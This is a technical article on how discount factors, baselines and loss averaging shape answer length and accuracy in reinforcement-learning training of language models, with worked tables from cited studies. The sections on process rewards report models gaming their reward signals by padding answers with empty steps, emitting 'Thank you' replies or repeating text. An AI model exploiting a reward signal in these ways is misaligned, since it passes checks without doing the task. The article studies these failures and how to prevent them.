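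Setting γ below 1 favors shorter answers even when the critic is exact. Lowering λ affects length only through the critic's errors, and can make answers longer or shorter. Fatemi and colleagues nonetheless advise developers who want shorter answers to lower λ rather than γ, because lowering γ shortens the horizon and may reduce accuracy.

### The missing factor γᵗ

Discounted training has another complication, which concerns the policy update itself. If the goal is the discounted return from the first token, an improvement at step t counts only γᵗ times as much, because its benefits arrive t steps later. The gradient of this goal therefore adds up the terms

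γᵗ · Âₜ · ∇ log π(token at step t | state at step t)

Most code uses discounted advantages but leaves out γᵗ. At γ = 1, the factor is always 1 and there is no mismatch.

For a terminal reward R, the raw return at step t is γ^(T−t−1)·R. Multiplying by γᵗ gives γ^(T−1)·R, which is the same for every token. At γ = 0.9999 and T = 10,000, the weights before subtracting a baseline are:

| Token | With γᵗ | Without γᵗ |
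|---|---|---|
| First | 0.37·R | 0.37·R |
| Middle | 0.37·R | 0.61·R |
| Last | 0.37·R | 1.00·R |

To optimize the exact discounted objective, a developer can multiply the terminal reward by γ^(T−1) and train with γ = 1. Common implementations instead give later tokens more weight than this objective implies.

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) offers two interpretations of the usual practice and tests both with PPO on simulated robots. The tests use one-step errors instead of GAE so that λ doesn't affect the results.

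#### If the goal is undiscounted

Under the first interpretation, the goal is the undiscounted return, so leaving out γᵗ is correct and the discounted critic causes the bias. Schulman and colleagues take this view and treat γ as a way to reduce noise. Zhang and colleagues compared five values of γ from 0.95 to 1 on six tasks. The best value was always below 1, even though they measured undiscounted return.

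Noise did not explain all of the benefit of discounting. Zhang and colleagues gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, which should reduce noise. This was mostly harmless or helpful at γ = 0.99, but it substantially reduced performance on four of the six tasks at γ = 1. The extra samples required the critic to make predictions for states it had not trained on, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that the critic generalised less well at γ = 1.

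They then used undiscounted critics that counted rewards only up to a fixed horizon. The best horizon was usually shorter than the full episode. But when they trained the network on all horizons up to 1,024 steps at once, the longest horizon was almost always among the best. They conclude that γ also affects how easily the network learns useful internal features.

#### If the goal is discounted

Under the second interpretation, the goal is the discounted return, and leaving out γᵗ is an error that sometimes helps. Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with and without the factor on 12 combinations of robot and γ. The version without it achieved a higher discounted return in eight of them.

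They attribute this to the factor γᵗ almost removing later steps from training, even though those steps can still help the network learn useful features. To test the idea, they kept γᵗ for the policy and trained a second output of the same network with the remaining weight, 1 − γᵗ. This improved on the version with the factor in all eight cases and roughly matched the version without it in five.

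They then reversed the sign of the rewards late in each episode, so that good behaviour late in the episode differed from good behaviour earlier. The version with γᵗ now did much better in 10 of 12 cases. Leaving out the factor therefore helps when late steps teach behaviour that is also useful early on, and hurts otherwise.

These experiments give little reason to expect that γ < 1 would help a language model's critic in the same way. The robots received rewards throughout an episode and their networks were trained from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned useful features from text and usually receives one reward at the end.

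### What to log

A developer can detect most of these problems by logging a few quantities during training.

One check compares the critic's average prediction at each token position with the average return of the responses that reached that position. In VC-PPO, the warning sign was predictions that were too low at early positions. The check leaves out responses that ended earlier because long answers fail more often, so the true average return may be lower at later positions.

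If the critic is accurate, the average advantage at each token position should be close to 0. Logging the end token separately is useful because training can make sequences longer or shorter if that token's average advantage differs from that of other tokens at similar positions.

**Explained variance.** This measures how much of the variation in returns the critic predicts:

1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

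Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant prediction. Yuan and colleagues write that it should become low during pretraining, but under this usual definition it should rise. A constant bias doesn't affect it, so a critic that is always 0.3 too low has the same explained variance as one without that bias. The average error therefore needs a separate plot. If every answer receives the same reward, as on the four unsolvable problems, explained variance is undefined.

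**Length of correct and incorrect answers.** The average answer length can fall even if neither correct nor incorrect answers get shorter. For the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, Fatemi and colleagues report that correct answers on MATH500 average 3,518 tokens and incorrect ones average 11,519, with about 83% correct. If accuracy rose to 90% and both averages stayed the same, the overall average would fall from about 4,900 to 4,300 tokens. If correct answers get shorter and accuracy falls, the critic's early predictions are the first thing to check.

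## Training without a critic

Methods without a critic cannot predict the return from a partial answer, so they usually give every token of a response the same weight. With a terminal reward and γ = 1, the resulting update is correct on average but noisier than one computed with an accurate critic.

### The response as a single action

At γ = 1, a terminal reward R is the return of every token. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the policy gradient simplifies:

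Σ R · ∇ log π(token at step t | state at step t) = R · ∇ log π(response | prompt)

The right-hand side is the update for a single action, the whole response, with a single reward.

When γ < 1, the whole response can be treated as one action with the reward γ^(T−1)·R only if the update includes the factor γᵗ, which most code leaves out.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, used the single-action view to argue against PPO for training on human preferences. They returned to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method from 1992, and combined it with a leave-one-out baseline that Wouter Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. This combination, RLOO, samples k answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

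Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other k−1 rewards) / (k−1)

If two of four answers are right, the other three rewards average 1/3 for a right answer and 2/3 for a wrong one. Subtracting this average as a baseline gives advantages of 2/3 and −2/3. The estimate stays unbiased because the baseline doesn't depend on the answer it is subtracted from, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also notes. GRPO's group average includes the answer's own reward. Before rescaling, this only multiplies each advantage by (k−1)/k, where k is the number of answers in the group, which gives 0.5 and −0.5 here.

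Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on summaries and dialogue, and GPT-4 compared the results with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won:

| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | Other three answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
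| Token-level policy gradient | Critic, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The two middle rows come closest to a direct test of the single-action view, and they show no benefit from treating each token as an action. The large gap to PPO is harder to interpret. PPO's dialogue answers with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so PPO may have been poorly tuned. The context was also limited to 512 tokens. Yuan and colleagues later obtained higher scores from PPO with a pretrained critic than from GRPO on long mathematical reasoning.

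### What response-level rewards can replace

A single score for the whole response might seem to discard information about which tokens were good. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove that it can still give an unbiased gradient, even if each token has a true reward that nobody observes. Their theorem assumes that the score of a response equals the discounted sum of these hidden rewards:

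score = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)R_T

The exact gradient weights the token at step t by γᵗ times the expected return from that step. The rewards before that token depend only on earlier text, so adding their discounted sum to the weight acts like a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged. The discounted rewards before the token and from it onward add up to the score of the whole response, so this score can be the weight for every token.

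He and colleagues state that the result holds for any γ, which is true only because the assumption already includes the discount in the score. A verifier that gives 1 for every correct answer satisfies the assumption at γ = 1, with a single hidden reward of 1 at the end. At γ = 0.9999, the same hidden reward would require a score of 0.37 for a correct 10,000-token answer. They acknowledge that a terminal reward needs the factor γ^(T−1) unless γ = 1.

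The theorem covers the average update, but not how much individual updates vary around it. He et al. themselves expect PPO to have smoother updates if its critic is well initialised, because its baseline changes as the answer becomes more or less promising. GRPO and RLOO use the same baseline for every token in an answer.

### Discounting inside GRPO

To add a discount to GRPO, a developer multiplies each terminal reward by γ^(T−1) and then compares the rewards within the group:

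Aᵢ = (γ^(Tᵢ−1)·Rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

where the average and standard deviation are those of the discounted rewards. The discount has to come first, because subtracting the average before discounting would favour long wrong answers.

Ayoub and colleagues discount only the reward for correctness, not the reward for correct formatting. They also count only the reasoning tokens as steps, so the model gains nothing by shortening the final answer or leaving out required formatting.

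Suppose a group has two correct answers, of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 5,000 and 9,000. The advantages are:

| Answer | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1.00 | +1.06 | +1.46 |
| Correct, 8,000 tokens | +1.00 | +0.94 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.92 |
| Wrong, 9,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.92 |

In this mixed group, γ works as expected. The gap between the correct answers grows from 0.12 at γ = 0.99999 to 1.08 at γ = 0.9999.

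GRPO's standard formula contains no γ, so a γ setting in a training library affects GRPO only if the code applies it. In a library that also offers PPO, the setting may exist for PPO alone. A developer using TRL or verl, two popular open-source libraries, can check by running the group above through the advantage calculation and the loss at γ = 1 and γ = 0.9999. If nothing changes, the setting has no effect. If the two wrong answers get different advantages, the code is discounting after the comparison. Discounting the score in the reward function avoids this uncertainty, as long as the library doesn't discount it again.

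### Dividing by the standard deviation

When every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation almost removes the influence of γ. Take four correct answers of 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 tokens:

| Length | Divided, γ = 0.9999 | Divided, γ = 0.99999 | Not divided, γ = 0.9999 | Not divided, γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | +1.35 | +1.34 | +0.0271 | +0.0030 |
| 1,000 | +0.44 | +0.45 | +0.0088 | +0.0010 |
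| 1,200 | −0.46 | −0.45 | −0.0091 | −0.0010 |
| 1,400 | −1.33 | −1.34 | −0.0267 | −0.0030 |

For answers much shorter than the effective horizon, γ^(T−1) is approximately 1 − (1−γ)(T−1). Each reward's difference from the average is then proportional to 1−γ, and so is the standard deviation. The factor cancels, leaving

Aᵢ ≈ (average length − Tᵢ) / standard deviation of the lengths

The scale of the differences in length also cancels. Four correct answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens would get almost the same advantages as those in the table, so a difference of three tokens would affect the update about as much as a difference of 600.

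(The table uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the group size N. Code that divides by N−1 would make the divided advantages 13% smaller in a group of four.)

At γ = 1, all four rewards are equal and every advantage is 0, but a γ even slightly below 1 creates a strong preference for short answers. If the code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, this preference is weaker when γ is extremely close to 1. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages in the example would be about a third smaller at γ = 0.999999.

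Choosing γ close to 1 therefore protects accuracy less than one would expect from the discounted return, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation keeps the length pressure strong in all-correct groups. These groups become common as a model improves. With eight answers per prompt, fewer than 2% of groups are all correct at a success rate of 60%, but about 66% are at a success rate of 95%. The pressure in all-correct groups hardly depends on γ, but if shortening makes some answers wrong, the groups become mixed and correctness counts again.

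#### Making the pressure depend on γ again

Without the division, the advantages are about ten times smaller at γ = 0.99999 than at 0.9999, as the last two columns of the table show. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing the division for a different reason: even at γ = 1, it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved. With one correct answer out of eight, the advantages are +0.875 and −0.125 without the division and +2.65 and −0.38 with it, about three times larger. With four correct out of eight, the division doubles them.

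*Part I* tested removing the division by the standard deviation in experiments with γ = 1. On easy problems, where nearly all rewards became equal, dividing by a tiny standard deviation produced very large gradients, and training was more stable without it. On hard problems, removing it made little difference. The experiments also favoured subtracting the group's average but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This too should restore the influence of γ, as long as the batch contains both right and wrong answers. If the batch standard deviation is 0.5, the 800-token answer has an advantage of 0.054 at γ = 0.9999 instead of 1.35.

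DAPO discards groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong. If this filter checks correctness before discounting, all-correct groups no longer push the model toward shorter answers.

Without a discount, only the KL penalty drives the update when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four problems it could not solve, and report that its outputs quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suspect that short answers incur a lower KL penalty. This is doubtful if their code averages the penalty over tokens, as GRPO usually does, because shorter answers would not automatically incur a lower penalty. On eight problems, the model reached 100% accuracy and then stopped making progress.

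### Dividing the loss by response length

Even at γ = 1, GRPO's original loss treats long and short responses differently. It averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group, so a token in a response of length T has weight A/T, where A is the response's advantage.

As in PPO, this weakens the penalty per token for long wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues argue that the policy therefore comes to favour them. Among correct answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly per token, which favours brevity.

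Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the length, and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on competition mathematics, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Under both methods, answers got longer while the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, whose wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, this experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from dividing by length.

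Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, including those in TRL and verl, as of March 2025. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Open-Reasoner-Zero was one of the five, so its long answers at γ = λ = 1 come from a loss that also weights tokens by response length.

#### The objection and the theorems

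Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response increases the numerator as well as the denominator, because the sum over its tokens has more terms. This is true of the size of the loss, but the single-action view shows why the bias remains. The sum over tokens is what makes up the log-probability of the whole response, so an unbiased update needs all of its terms. Dividing by T changes the update for the response to

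(A/T) · ∇ log π(response | prompt)

If the baseline b is fixed and there is no clipping or division by the standard deviation, this is exactly the update for a reward of (R−b)/T. With b = 0.5, correct answers of 500 and 2,000 tokens get rewards of 0.001 and 0.00025, and wrong answers of the same lengths get −0.001 and −0.00025. The reward is therefore higher for the shorter of the two correct answers and the longer of the two wrong ones, as Liu and colleagues claim.

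Fatemi and colleagues reach much the same conclusion through two theorems. In one, they show that lowering the probability of the token that ends a response reduces the loss if the advantage is negative, and raising it reduces the loss if the advantage is positive. They conclude that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses.

This conclusion is too strong because the theorem holds every earlier token fixed. In a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, a negative advantage also reduces the probability of the 999 tokens that continued the answer. If stopping earlier or later makes no difference to the chance of success, these effects cancel on average when all tokens have equal weight.

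Their other theorem compares two correct answers with the same advantage that begin with different tokens. The first token of the shorter answer gets a larger gradient if

ρ(short) · f(short) > (T(short) / T(long)) · κ · ρ(long) · f(long)

Here ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, f measures how strongly the token's log-probability responds to the network's final outputs, and κ depends on how the network's parameters affect those outputs. If ρ and f are the same for both answers and κ is close to 1, the first token of a 500-token answer gets four times the gradient of the first token of a 2,000-token answer. This ratio of lengths comes from GRPO's division by T, so the theorem supports Liu and colleagues' argument.

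#### Why this is not a discount

Dividing by length changes the weight of each update, whereas discounting changes the rewards that are compared within the group. A discount leaves a wrong answer at 0 whatever its length, but dividing by length favours long wrong answers over short ones. When every answer in a group is correct and γ = 1, every advantage is 0, so dividing by length has no effect. A discount would still favour the shorter answers.

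Dividing by length has no horizon either. Doubling an answer's length halves the weight per token, whether the answer grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens or from 10,000 to 20,000. With discounting at γ = 0.9999, the first change reduces a correct answer's reward by 10% and the second by 63%.

The apparent reward (R−b)/T also shifts during training, because b rises with the success rate. GRPO with this division therefore doesn't maximise a fixed return that weighs accuracy against length. Once every answer is correct, it stops favouring short ones. Setting γ = 1 doesn't remove the effect of dividing by T, so a developer who sees answers grow in an undiscounted run needs to check how the code averages the loss.

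#### Choosing how to average

DAPO divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens, which gives tokens in long and short responses equal weight. Suppose a group contains a correct answer of 500 tokens and a wrong one of 1,500, and Dr. GRPO uses a constant of 2,000:

| Method | Weight per token, correct answer | Weight per token, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |
| DAPO | +0.0005 | −0.0005 |
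| Dr. GRPO | +0.000125 | −0.000125 |

Fatemi and colleagues point out that removing the division by length without dividing by a constant instead can make the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times larger, which would require adjusting other settings.

Weighting all tokens equally does not always give the best accuracy. *Part I* compared averaging within each response with averaging over all tokens, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Averaging over all tokens worked better for the base model, especially on hard problems. For the version that had already been trained further, averaging within each response worked better on most datasets. The paper suggests that this version's reasoning was already stable, so equal token weights were unnecessary or even harmful.

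*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct and wrong answers and found the same accuracy trends with Dr. GRPO as with standard GRPO. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls existing averaging methods heuristic and proposes learning the token weights instead. There is therefore stronger evidence that dividing by length affects how long wrong answers become than that removing the division improves accuracy.

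## Rewards that arrive before the end of the sequence

A verifier scores an answer once, at the end, but developers can also reward good reasoning along the way. They usually do this with a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step, typically a line or a short paragraph. If the scores are positive and the return is their sum, adding steps to an answer increases its return.

Suppose that every reasoning step scores 0.9 and that γ applies once per reasoning step:

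| Reasoning steps | Sum at γ = 1 | Sum at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 18 | 7.9 |
| Any number | no limit | always below 9 |

Discounting caps the total, but each extra step still adds something. It also shrinks the terminal reward R. If a correct answer has T reasoning steps, one more step with a score of r changes its return by

γ^(T−1) · (γr − (1−γ)R)

Padding therefore increases the return whenever R is below γr/(1−γ). For r = 0.9, this threshold is 8.1 at γ = 0.9 and 89.1 at γ = 0.99. Padding a wrong answer, for which R = 0, always increases the return.

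### Padding in practice

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics with PPO. They added process scores to the verifier's reward, which they weighted five times as heavily. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some only a single word or emoji. One such answer had a return of 146.42, and a step containing only the word "nothing" scored 0.13.

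Accuracy on MATH was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training with the verifier alone. With the process scores added, it was 11.2% after the first epoch. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, cites other studies that found the same padding, as well as models that exploit the scores by writing extremely few steps.

A fixed penalty per step does not reliably prevent padding. Gao and colleagues tested one on artificially padded solutions, and some of these still scored higher than the original. The penalty has to exceed any reward a padding step can receive, and it then applies to useful steps too.

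### Rewarding only the change in progress

Padding has a precedent in older work. An agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect them repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. It uses a potential Φ, a number for each state that measures progress, such as the estimated chance of a correct answer. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is

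γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

When the return adds up these rewards over N steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

γ^N · Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The potential of the first state depends only on the prompt. If the final state has a potential of 0, the extra rewards lower the return of every answer to that prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment.

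For example, let γ = 1 and let the potential be 0.3 at the prompt, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 after the next three steps, and 0 at the end. The extra rewards are 0.2, 0, 0.3 and −0.8. The second is 0 because the potential did not change on that step. Together they add up to −0.3.

The γ in this formula must be the same as in the return, or the potentials no longer cancel. If the return uses γ = 0.99 but the extra reward is the plain difference Φ(next) − Φ(now), every intermediate state adds a small positive amount to the return, and the model gains by lingering in promising states. If the formula uses 0.99 but the return uses γ = 1, each intermediate state subtracts 0.01 times its potential from the return, which acts as a hidden length penalty.

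#### The final state

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can make an agent prefer a worse ending if the final potential isn't zero. In one example, the agent can end in a state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first at any γ above about 0.1.

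The potential must therefore be 0 wherever a sequence stops, including where a length limit cuts it off. If only the last extra reward is set to 0, the potential of the state before the end remains in the sum. In a language model, a leftover final potential would act as a second terminal reward and could favour a wrong answer that looked promising.

#### What shaping can and cannot change

From any step onward, the extra rewards add up to minus the potential of the current state. With λ = 1, they therefore act as a baseline, which can reduce noise but leaves the expected update unchanged. If a GRPO implementation sums them into a single score per response, every answer to a prompt gets the same added term, −Φ(first state), which cancels when the answers are compared within the group. Exact shaping therefore gives no direct preference for well-reasoned answers over other correct ones.

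Gao and colleagues instead rewarded each reasoning step with its process score minus the next step's score, and the final step gets no process score. The process rewards then sum to the first step's score, however long the answer is. But the return from a later step still includes that step's own score, so continuing can still appear better than finishing. Their other repair, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to 0, so extra steps can't add reward.

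Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with differences and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% with the verifier alone. The repairs prevented the collapse, but the process scores improved accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

### Scoring an answer by its worst step

Adding steps to an answer can't raise its lowest step score. Ten steps of 0.9 and twenty steps of 0.9 both have a minimum of 0.9. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this minimum as the return for every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one, and gives later steps a return of 0.

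To keep the usual code, which adds up rewards, they multiply each score rᵢ by a weight:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ)

As τ approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight, and at γ = 1 the weighted sum equals the minimum. They used τ = 0.1, so the sum only approximates the minimum. If one step scores 0.2 and nine score 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.206, and ten more steps of 0.9 raise it to 0.212. Padding the sequence with these steps therefore adds about 0.006, whereas it would add 9 to a plain sum.

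#### The experiment

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. They compared a verifier, a process reward model, and a combination in which only a tenth of the problems had a verifier's reward. For the 7-billion-parameter maths model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5 |
| Verifier only | 48.3 |
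| Process scores only, worst step | 49.3 |
| Process scores and some verifier rewards, worst step | 53.3 |
| Process scores, summed | about 30 after 80 updates |

Both runs with summed scores, one with verifier rewards and one without, collapsed at update 25. The process reward model scored general thinking steps higher than attempts at a solution, so the model learned to think without solving anything. The worst-step runs matched the accuracy of verifier-only training on MATH-500 in about 30% as many updates.

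The combined run's five-point average lead over the verifier-only run is less solid than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined run scored 82.5% and the other 60%. The reported scores also come from each run's best checkpoint.

#### Too few steps

The minimum step score can fall with each added step, so it can favour answers that are too short. When trained on process scores alone, the model eventually began to write empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." The process reward model gave these high scores because it judged each step with no information that the response ended there. The failure began at update 270 in the run shown and occurred in every experiment without a verifier. Adding verifier rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented it.

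Cheng and colleagues ran into another failure when they subtracted an average score, the baseline, at each reasoning step. Answers with more steps had more subtracted in total, so the model learned to put all its reasoning into one very long step. To prevent this, they spread the baseline over tokens and divided by the maximum length instead of the response length.

### A separate discount for each reward

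When several rewards share a single γ, they all fade at the same rate. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, gave each reward type m its own γₘ. With λ = 1, their advantage is

Âₜ = Σₗ Σₘ γₘ^l · r(m, t+l) − V(sₜ)

where r(m, t+l) is the reward of type m that arrives l tokens after token t.

Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview and then trained with PPO. Responses could have up to 14,336 tokens. The reward for correctness arrived at the end and depended on length. It fell from 2 to 1 as correct responses grew longer, and rose from −10 to 0 as wrong responses grew longer. Responses that exceeded the limit received a penalty of 10.

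Long wrong answers were penalized less than short ones, so the model began to repeat itself on hard questions. Yeo and colleagues added a penalty of 0.05 for each token in a repeated run of 40 tokens, and found that penalizing those tokens directly worked better than applying a single penalty to the whole response.

A low γ keeps this penalty close to its cause. If a response ends with 1,000 penalized tokens, the penalty's contribution to the return is:

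| Position | γ = 1 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated token | −50 | −31.6 | −5.0 |
| 2,000 tokens earlier | −50 | −4.3 | 0.0 |

At γ = 1, the return for sound reasoning long before the repetition includes the full penalty, which is far larger than any reward for a correct answer.

#### Results for each pair of discounts

Yeo and colleagues tested six combinations, with these accuracies in per cent:

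| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

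Lowering the correctness γ from 1 to 0.999 reduced accuracy on all four benchmarks at either repetition discount, and at 0.99 the model did worse than before reinforcement learning. But 0.999 is already a steep discount for answers of this length, since the first token of a 5,000-token answer receives only 0.7% of the final reward. The experiment doesn't show whether 0.9999 would also reduce accuracy. Discounting the negative rewards for wrong answers also favours longer wrong answers, which complicates the comparison.

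The case for a low γ on the repetition penalty is weaker. With γ = 1 for the correctness reward, a repetition γ of 0.999 did better than 1 on three benchmarks, but 0.99 did worse than 1 on three. Yeo and colleagues still used 0.99 in most of their other runs with the penalty.

#### Abandoning approaches sooner

With a lower correctness γ, the model switched approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that did not seem to lead immediately to an answer. Yeo and colleagues measured this by counting how often "alternatively," appeared in its reasoning. They suggest that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer received much reward, so training undervalued the intermediate results that led to it.

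This explanation fits the arithmetic, but the word count is a crude measure. In another experiment, they took a fall in the same count as a sign that the model was exploiting the length reward. Frequent switching can therefore accompany either useful exploration or impatience, and here only the drop in accuracy points to impatience.

### The length effect of the KL penalty

The per-token KL penalty also arrives throughout the sequence. At γ = 1, the penalties sum to β times the log of the ratio of the whole response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, which is the form Gao and colleagues use. A single token's penalty can be negative, but its average over the policy's possible next tokens can't, so the expected sum grows with length if the policy keeps differing from the reference.

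With β = 0.001 and an average log-ratio of 0.05 per token, the penalty is 0.05 for 1,000 tokens and 0.5 for 10,000. This is similar to a fixed penalty per token, and training can reduce it by shortening answers as well as by staying closer to the reference model. However, the end token is also part of the ratio, so ending early adds to the penalty if the reference model would rarely stop at that point.

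The policy that best balances reward and undiscounted penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model. Two correct answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, whatever their lengths. At γ = 1, the penalty therefore pulls lengths towards those of the reference model and doesn't always favour short answers.

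Yeo and colleagues may have observed this pull when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without first fine-tuning it on long reasoning. Its answers became shorter and then longer again, but never longer than the base model's. As the answers lengthened, the policy's divergence from the base model fell. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty drew the length back, which a run without the penalty would test.

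Discounting the penalty would limit its sum, but it would also let the policy drift more freely late in a response. Lowering β reduces the penalty without this imbalance.

### Choosing γ by reward type

The right γ depends on how many steps can separate a reward from its causes, and on whether the rewards must sum to a particular total.

| Reward | Suggested γ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Final correctness, or a penalty for exceeding the limit | 1 | Accuracy fell at 0.999 on all four of Yeo and colleagues' benchmarks |
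| Penalty for a local fault such as repetition | Try 0.999 as well as 1 | Small and mixed differences in the same experiment |
| Change in a potential | The same γ as the return | Proof by Ng and colleagues |
| Positive step scores | 1, using the worst step instead of the sum | Summed scores collapsed in Cheng and colleagues' experiment |
| Per-token KL penalty | 1 | The terms add up to the whole-response penalty only at this value |

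The suggestions for correctness and repetition are based on a single 8-billion-parameter model. Rewards for correct formatting can also have their own γ, and Ayoub and colleagues leave them undiscounted.

Separate discounts are simple to implement at λ = 1, because the critic only has to predict the combined return. With λ below 1, each one-step error contains γV(sₜ₊₁), and no single γ is correct when V predicts a sum of returns with different discounts. The critic must therefore predict the return for each discount separately, and the code must compute the errors for each one before adding up the advantages.

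## Using a discount to shorten reasoning

Long reasoning is slow and expensive. Each new token requires computation over all the earlier ones, and the memory that holds them grows with the answer, so a server can handle fewer users at once. Many of these tokens may also be unnecessary. Fatemi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on moderately sized sets of maths problems often shortens answers at first without lowering accuracy.

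A discount factor below 1 rewards a model more for shorter correct answers. In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, however, a correctness γ of 0.999 lowered accuracy on every benchmark. Ayoub and colleagues argue that a γ close enough to 1 can shorten answers without reducing accuracy, and they support this with a theorem, a training procedure and experiments.

### Blackwell optimality

The theorem uses Blackwell optimality, a concept the mathematician David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal among the available policies for every discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1, meaning every γ with γ₀ ≤ γ < 1 for some γ₀ below 1.

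Suppose that three policies are available, each with a fixed answer length. Their returns are:

| Policy | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.99997 | γ = 0.99999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.543 | 0.582 | 0.594 | 0.600 |
| 66% correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.442 | 0.585 | 0.634 | 0.660 |
| 66% correct, 5,000 tokens | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.628 | 0.660 |

At γ = 1, the two more accurate policies have the same return. The 4,000-token policy has the highest return at every γ between about 0.999968 and 1, so it is Blackwell optimal.

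If the number of policies is finite, at least one of them must be Blackwell optimal. With at most H tokens per answer, the return of any policy is a polynomial in γ:

J(γ) = c₁ + c₂γ + … + c_H·γ^(H−1)

where cₜ is the probability that the model finishes a correct answer with exactly t tokens. Two different polynomials of this kind cross at most H−1 times. Among finitely many policies there is therefore a last crossing below 1, after which the ranking no longer changes. Polynomials are also continuous, so a policy that leads all the way up to γ = 1 can't have a lower return than another policy at γ = 1 itself.

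The weights of a neural network can represent too many policies to treat as a finite set. Ayoub and colleagues solve this by considering greedy decoding, in which the deployed model always picks its most probable token. With a limited vocabulary and length, there are only finitely many ways to assign one next token to each possible text. Training, however, samples tokens at random and raises the average return of those samples. The theorem describes the best greedy policy, which training may not find.

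### Accuracy first, then length

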